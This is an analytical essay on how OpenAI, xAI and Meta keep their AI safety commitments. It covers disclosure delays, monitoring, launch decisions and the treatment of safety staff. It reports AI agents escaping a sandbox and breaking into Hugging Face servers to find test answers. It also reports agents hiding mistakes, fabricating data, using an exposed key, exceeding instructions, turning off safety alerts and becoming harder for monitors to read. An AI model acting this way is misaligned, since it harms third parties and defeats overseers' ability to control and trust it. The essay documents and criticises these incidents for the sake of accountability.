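Outsiders can check whether a company follows its framework only if the company publishes what it found. OpenAI promises to release results for "major deployments", and Meta promises a report with each frontier release "in a timely manner". In the 2025 version of its framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" benchmark results, and it could withhold parts of them. All three companies have released models whose reports were, or appear to have been, missing or late.

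OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This explanation is consistent with the framework OpenAI published the next day, which covers frontier models and other releases that might plausibly reach a threshold. But OpenAI decides which models those are, and without a system card outsiders could not check its decision.

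xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, on 20 August. During those six weeks Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. People outside xAI had to take this on trust while the public was already using Grok 4.

Meta's case is less certain. It presented the safety report for Muse Spark as part of the model's launch on 8 April 2026 and said the report contained the full results, but the published version is dated 28 April. Meta may have released the report late, or the date may refer to a revised edition. If it was late, people who used Muse Spark in its first weeks could not have known that Meta had rated the model "high risk" before safeguards, because both launch posts omitted the rating. Meta did better with the next model. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated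 9 July, the day the model came out, and gives the "high risk" rating on the first page.

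## OpenAI's handling of dangerous models and incidents in 2026

OpenAI published its first safety framework two and a half years before events tested its strictest rules. Three times between July and November 2026, the company had to weigh its rules against its schedule: its models broke into another company's systems, a new model reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of that model's successor.

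### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

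OpenAI wrote in its technical report that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were cheating on a test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

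OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, one day later, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The team did discover the activity in OpenAI's own network, but the company needed Hugging Face's findings to recognise the break-in.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut down the service, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

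At least one alarm worked and people decided to continue anyway, so better detection alone would not have fixed this problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was. The company is now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test.

The July announcement did not mention these warnings. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 28 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. It disclosed the decision of 27 June, probably the most embarrassing fact in the affair. OpenAI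 had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check the report's key findings.

### The August pause

OpenAI shut down the research model's workloads by 23 July and stopped its training two days later. That model was never meant for sale, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, and the company restarted it on 28 August.

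OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a sum. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. One continuing cost does have a number. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. With a fixed supply of chips, this means OpenAI can do only

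100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83%

of the monitored work it could do without monitoring.

Some of this delay is weak evidence of restraint, because agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's research network and even a careless company would have had to stop and rebuild those parts. OpenAI's decisions to wait longer before restarting the largest run and to add extra monitoring are better evidence, since a careless company could have done neither. However, outsiders learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, and they have to take OpenAI's word for its extent.

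### How OpenAI released a "Critical" model

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

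The framework's rules for Critical models also cover development, so OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

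The same post said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's condition for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if OpenAI's leadership judges the safeguards adequate.

OpenAI therefore confirmed the danger and approved the safeguards on the same day. According to the published dates, Astra was never formally Critical without approved safeguards, so the framework's rule on halting development did not apply. In OpenAI's favour, it had restricted work on Astra for more than three weeks when it only suspected the danger.

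The standard for those safeguards was also still changing. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and it released Astra 16 days later. *Path to Astra* describes two dangers that the safeguards must cover: criminals using the model for attacks, and the model taking harmful actions on its own. It gives no figure for how reliably the safeguards must work.

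### The safeguards and their tests

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It also monitors the model while customers use it and can stop actions that appear unauthorised. The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
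| Tried to attack surrounding systems in a simulation based on the July incident, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

These are large improvements, but the significance of the zero depends on how many tests were run. When an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If OpenAI had run 300 simulations, for example, Astra might still misbehave in up to 1% of such situations. Customers giving the model millions of tasks would eventually encounter even much rarer failures.

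The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This can be consistent with OpenAI's own results, because a model may improve on the behaviour its developer tests for and get worse on something similar. But the finding makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that behaves most as people intend.

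At launch, OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company found this mainly in tests where it had told the model to evade its monitors, and it saw fewer violations of safety restrictions overall. Still, the difficulty of monitoring Astra weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on. It also makes the halved number of flags ambiguous, since a monitor raises fewer flags both when a model behaves better and when its misbehaviour is harder to see.

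This weakness is public because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also released the system card with the model, which it had not done for GPT-4.1, and lists later changes to the card (OpenAI, 2026). In an entry dated 22 September, it reported that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

### The wiki incident

The day after Astra's release, an outside team led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that it had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to set rules within weeks for reporting such behaviour.

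The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounted a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI had treated the wiki incident as a research finding, whereas the July incident had security consequences for another company. The distinction is reasonable, but the agents had still written to a website OpenAI did not own, and its owner had an interest in knowing.

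OpenAI also argued that neither it nor its field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend). The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Those deadlines cover serious incidents, so they may not have applied to the wiki, but by signing the code OpenAI had already accepted the principle of reporting to a timetable.

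### Reporting rules and six incidents

OpenAI published the promised rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, any employee may flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it further. A case does not have to involve harm or a wider pattern to qualify for publication.

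*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, usually involving other companies, take longer. Staff who want to publish a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Legal or security obligations can delay publication on any track.

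OpenAI published six reports with the rules:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote unrelated instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore its developers.
- During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models left themselves notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model used a private access key that someone had exposed online, then fabricated the earnings figures it had failed to find.
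- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking, in one case to cite the file as a source.
- Agents in separate training environments exchanged requests and answers through an internal service.
- Agents working together put a workbook on the public internet despite instructions to use only local files.

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* noted OpenAI's caution that these cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. They do show how long the company used to wait. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* listed when OpenAI discovered several of them, which allows a comparison with cases it disclosed at other times:

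| Incident | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed key and fabricated earnings | 25 May | 16 September | 114 days |
| Notes to hide mistakes | 9 July | 16 September | 69 days |
| Its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Instructions in summaries | 9 August | 16 September | 38 days |
| Agent reached a public chatbot | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |

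Before the rules existed, OpenAI was quick to disclose only the incident that another company had already made public. The last incident came four days after the rules, and OpenAI disclosed it within its shortest target time. In October it reported another internal incident for which it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). By publishing a failure before it could explain it, OpenAI gave up some control over the story. But its leaders still decide which cases count, and outsiders cannot see the ones they reject.

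### A second pause and a cancelled launch

The incident of 20 September also tested the response rules OpenAI had introduced in August. An agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. According to Mint, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

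Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. An agent's escape to the internet seems to warrant such an alert. If the escape received one, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI still reacted much faster than in July, and then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had added more precautions.

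OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This time OpenAI's own testers found that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to go beyond its assigned task without asking.

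*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade-off". The model had become less likely to give up on difficult work. This persistence is valuable to customers, but a persistent agent may also ignore a limit that stands in its way, as the agents did in July.

After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, and in this case it did so publicly. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called this a rare example of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and left the company with less to show there.

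Pulling Astra 6.1 set OpenAI back less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions, so it lost time and some training but not its main investment. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, a company that cared only about sales might have done the same, since customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI did not publish the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

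### Wider monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), dated 29 October, describes the monitoring system the company had built since July. Lightweight detectors screen the models' activity and pass doubtful cases to other AI models, which read the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Automated investigators then examine the few remaining cases more thoroughly and alert people to the serious ones.

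OpenAI admitted that its misalignment monitors had not been active during the July tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. It later replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. No outsider has published a check of this result, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the replay. An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the decision of 27 June showed.

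The research groups METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system as it stood in July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary, which the company had the right to redact. OpenAI widened its monitoring during and after the review to cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

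### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. It also rated the new model Critical for cyberattacks, so the release again depended on a judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the process behind such judgements. The company reviews safety at each stage, from research through internal use to release. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before customers get them. It also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to proceed. A safety case is more useful than a list of test scores because the company has to explain why the scores justify its decision. A reviewer can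 then challenge a particular step, which is most valuable when the reviewer does not work for the company.

OpenAI wrote in the same post that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Seven weeks between a cancelled model and its replacement is a real delay for a company that had planned to launch one model in September and another in October. It is also a short time to correct a model's dishonesty and overreach and confirm that the correction holds.

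The GPT-6.2 system cards cover the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether models mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions, get around restrictions or follow unauthorised requests from other agents. The company concedes that it cannot test every situation and that a model may notice a test and change its behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models. They are less useful for establishing that a model is safe enough, which is what the framework is meant to determine.

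### How far the evidence goes

Several of these decisions delayed OpenAI's products and used up computing power, and the company published facts that one concerned only with its image would have left out. Some of this began before the uproar. In July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, it had withdrawn an unreleased model that staff valued from internal use for further testing and described the problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed this but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news.

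The timing of the other steps leaves more doubt. OpenAI disclosed the July incident after Hugging Face had, and it published its reporting rules 12 days after outsiders had exposed the wiki incident. It was also preparing a public share sale, since delayed, and so had reason to reassure investors. But pressure does not make a change less real, and under the promise-keeping condition, pressure is one of the things that make a company keep its promises.

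OpenAI's control of the evidence is a more serious problem. Hugging Face had its own records, the Nightingale Collective had the wiki's edit history, and the UK AI Security Institute had its own tests. Each reported something less favourable than OpenAI had published. Outsiders are more likely to publicise bad news than good, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's other claims are too favourable. But the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account for the most important claims, including those about the sufficiency of Astra's safeguards and the July replay.

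OpenAI's reporting framework also sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and the company can change its monitoring without asking anyone. If chips run short or a rival pulls ahead, dropping monitoring will be an obvious way to save its 20% overhead, and people outside OpenAI might not notice.

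## Safety staff, dissent and the power to stop a launch

If OpenAI dropped its monitoring, its own staff would be the first to know. How a company treats its safety staff is also evidence of how seriously it takes safety. Researchers and chips assigned to safety can't be used for products, and an executive who lets someone else stop a launch may lose it. A careless company gives up more this way than a careful one, because its safety staff would find more to stop. A safety team with ample resources and real authority therefore meets the signalling condition, but a careless company could much more easily set up a team without authority for show.

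Outsiders learn about staffing mainly from leaks, departures and lawsuits, all of which can mislead. Unhappy people talk more than contented ones, someone may resign only because a rival offered more money, and former employees who sue are trying to win a case. Companies also keep personnel files private.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the team's work over the next four years. Few companies had put a number on their safety effort, and computing power is at least as scarce as money for an AI developer.

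Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, less than a year after making its four-year promise.

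The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and later grew to 1,000, the team would still be due only 20 units, or 2% of the new total. Since OpenAI published neither its total nor the team's share, only insiders could tell whether it was keeping the promise.

### Agreements not to criticise

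Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that contained such a provision. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

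OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone could silence people. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His criticism deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint, because few people would give up that much for a grievance they did not believe in. The threat also makes the silence of people who left before May 2024 weak evidence of whether they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work.

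### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for having "mishandled sensitive information", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the incident.

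A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and described their dismissals on X. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) carried their accounts:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
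| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had once needed access for work and could not get it removed |

Korbak said nobody had told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

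OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring and continuing to work with outside researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons for the firings.

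Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule and still lose their job for being troublesome, if the company forgives the same breach in others. Finding out would require knowing how OpenAI treated employees who committed similar breaches but hadn't criticised it, and only OpenAI has those records. It has ordinary reasons to keep them private, and a developer whose models can break into well-defended systems has good reason to guard its secrets. It could still let an outside lawyer examine the files and publish a conclusion.

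Whatever OpenAI's motive, the firings may discourage other staff. Anyone who works with METR now knows that its main contact at OpenAI lost his job and believes he was punished for his views. According to KSL, the three wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. Clear written rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators would reduce that fear, even if every dismissal was justified.

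David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned shortly before. He said that letting the companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law", because new model generations were now only weeks apart. A law could at least specify what employees may tell a regulator, which otherwise depends on each company's confidentiality rules.

### What outside assessors may hear

The dispute also affected Altman's 12 September promise that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. With such access, the public would depend less on individual employees daring to speak. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

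Assessors have much narrower access than employees. Apollo has a list of pre-approved employees, and its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

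Apollo's terms for publication are better in some ways. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but cannot demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which warns readers but doesn't tell them what the employee said.

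The assessors have useful work to do. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An independent auditor would check that. All three fired researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and they are clearly right about access to staff and messages.

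### Who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework defines the "OpenAI Leadership" that makes the final decision as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Under the same appendix, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

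The last rule is reasonable in an emergency, when OpenAI might need to withdraw a model within hours and a committee could dangerously delay that by not reaching a decision. But the rule is not limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. Altman could release a model while the group was still studying it, then decline to reappoint the members who objected. The board can reverse his decision, but it has to learn of the disagreement first. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to hide an overruled warning from staff.

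These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI's planned revision of the framework may change the balance of power.

The leadership of OpenAI's preparedness work has also changed often. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from his post as head of preparedness in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 to work on healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated safety governance under the advisory group and spread preparedness work across several teams. That could be a sensible reorganisation, but leaders who stay less than a year have little time to build the influence they need to resist a launch.

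### The foundation's veto

The strongest formal power to stop a launch at OpenAI lies outside the company's management. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which covers control of the company as well as safety. The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

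On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release.

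The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quoted court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested a model's delay. He said its requests for more data had caused delays at other times, and he reported no pushback. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's safety governance is substantive, because Kolter gave it in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman rather than in a press release. The testimony would be more informative if the public knew which models he meant and what worried the committee.

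Other parts of the arrangement are weaker. The coalition found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any dedicated staff. The committee can only stop what it hears about, and the public doesn't know whether anyone told it about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", on which the committee's powers depend.

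The same coalition had been more positive at first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal. The coalition's later criticism is therefore mostly about how the Foundation has used its powers.

The memorandum is a far stronger written commitment than a safety framework. It names particular people and powers, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's agreement. But it sets no fine for a breach, and outsiders have little way to check which interests a director considered when voting.

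### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

California's memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) both include the one-year deadline for a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how the company would keep the Foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

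In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano. He led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He advises the American government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. He also joined the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

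There is little doubt that Christiano thinks independently. He has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). A company interested only in appearances could have chosen a less critical expert. Still, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If Christiano and Kolter wanted the full board to overrule Altman, they would need the votes of four of those nine. The safety committee can act without that majority, but the board can change the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general.

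### How fair is the OpenAI Report Card?

A critical website, *OpenAI Report Card*, graded the company on its first year under the memorandum. It is advocacy, and its authors had already written to California's attorney general to complain about the board. Its claims vary in accuracy:

| Claim | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did the bare minimum on board independence | Accurate: the memorandum required one more nonprofit-only director, and OpenAI added one |
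| The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly | Overstated: the company must supply resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and no clause sets staffing for the committee |
| OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring | Partly right: the word "safely" disappeared from a tax filing for 2024, published in November 2025 |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams | True of Superalignment, but OpenAI says it moved preparedness work to other teams |

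If the company and the Foundation disagree about resources, the Foundation's board decides. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company, which would have to pay. An understaffed committee would therefore suggest that the Foundation had not asked for enough, not necessarily that the memorandum had been breached.

The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the earlier wording referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Under the memorandum, the directors must still consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Deleting the word therefore gives them slightly more room to argue that releasing a useful model quickly serves humanity best.

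### "Everyone's job" at xAI

By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. That month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org at xAI", according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. He attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

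"Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI had by then published a framework and tested models against a set of restricted questions. The speakers were also anonymous and had left a company they considered stuck behind its rivals. But their description fits how slowly xAI acted in January, when Grok was still making sexualised images that competing chatbots refused to make.

Musk's reply has some merit. A separate safety department can be the ceremonial body that Meyer and Rowan described, and it may lead engineers to think that safety is somebody else's problem. Some car factories make quality everyone's job, which works because any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line without losing their job.

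Nobody has shown that staff at xAI have the power to stop a launch. The company's current framework doesn't name anyone who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Musk can choose most of the board of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. An engineer who wanted to block a release that Musk supported would therefore have no published rule to rely on. One former employee said that people survived there "by shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

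Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025 and now leads an AI safety think tank, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). Kim worried that Grok could inflame discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In his complaint, he argues that his concerns were confirmed in July 2025, when Grok compared itself to Hitler.

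Grok's behaviour supports his warning, but it doesn't show why he lost his job. He also sued days before SpaceX went public, when a company has the most reason to settle quickly. If the case reaches trial, xAI may have to show who received his complaints and how they responded.

### Fewer people at X

X's staffing is better documented because Australia's eSafety Commissioner used a legal order to obtain figures from the company and published them in January 2024. Between Musk's takeover in October 2022 and May 2023, X cut its trust and safety staff, who write and enforce its content rules, by about 30% worldwide. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell by 80%, from 279 to 55.

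Twitter's initial account of the cuts was milder. In November 2022 Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said the first layoffs had cut about 15% of his organisation, compared with roughly half of the whole company. That may have been accurate at the time. Roth resigned within a week.

Headcount alone proves little, because a smaller team with better tools can do the same work. But eSafety also found that X was responding 20% more slowly to reports of hateful posts and 75% more slowly to reports of hateful private messages. The loss of engineers may have the longest-lasting effect, because they build the filters that let a small team moderate a large platform. In early 2024, X announced that it would hire 100 moderators for a new centre in Texas. This would replace some of the people it had cut, but it would not replace their tools.

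### Meta's former employees

Meta has used a contract to restrain a critic. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People*, in which she alleged, among other things, that the company had offered advertisers ways to reach teenagers who were feeling worthless. Meta invoked the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book.

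Meta called the book false and defamatory, and said it had fired her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. The arbitrator did not decide whether her claims were true. Meta would have lost a defamation case if they were, but a promise not to disparage covers true statements too. She had signed the agreement, and Meta was entitled to ask an arbitrator to enforce it. Still, Meta could have tried to prove in open court that the book was false, and it chose instead a process that considered only whether she had broken a contract. The order did not stop her from testifying to a Senate subcommittee that April.

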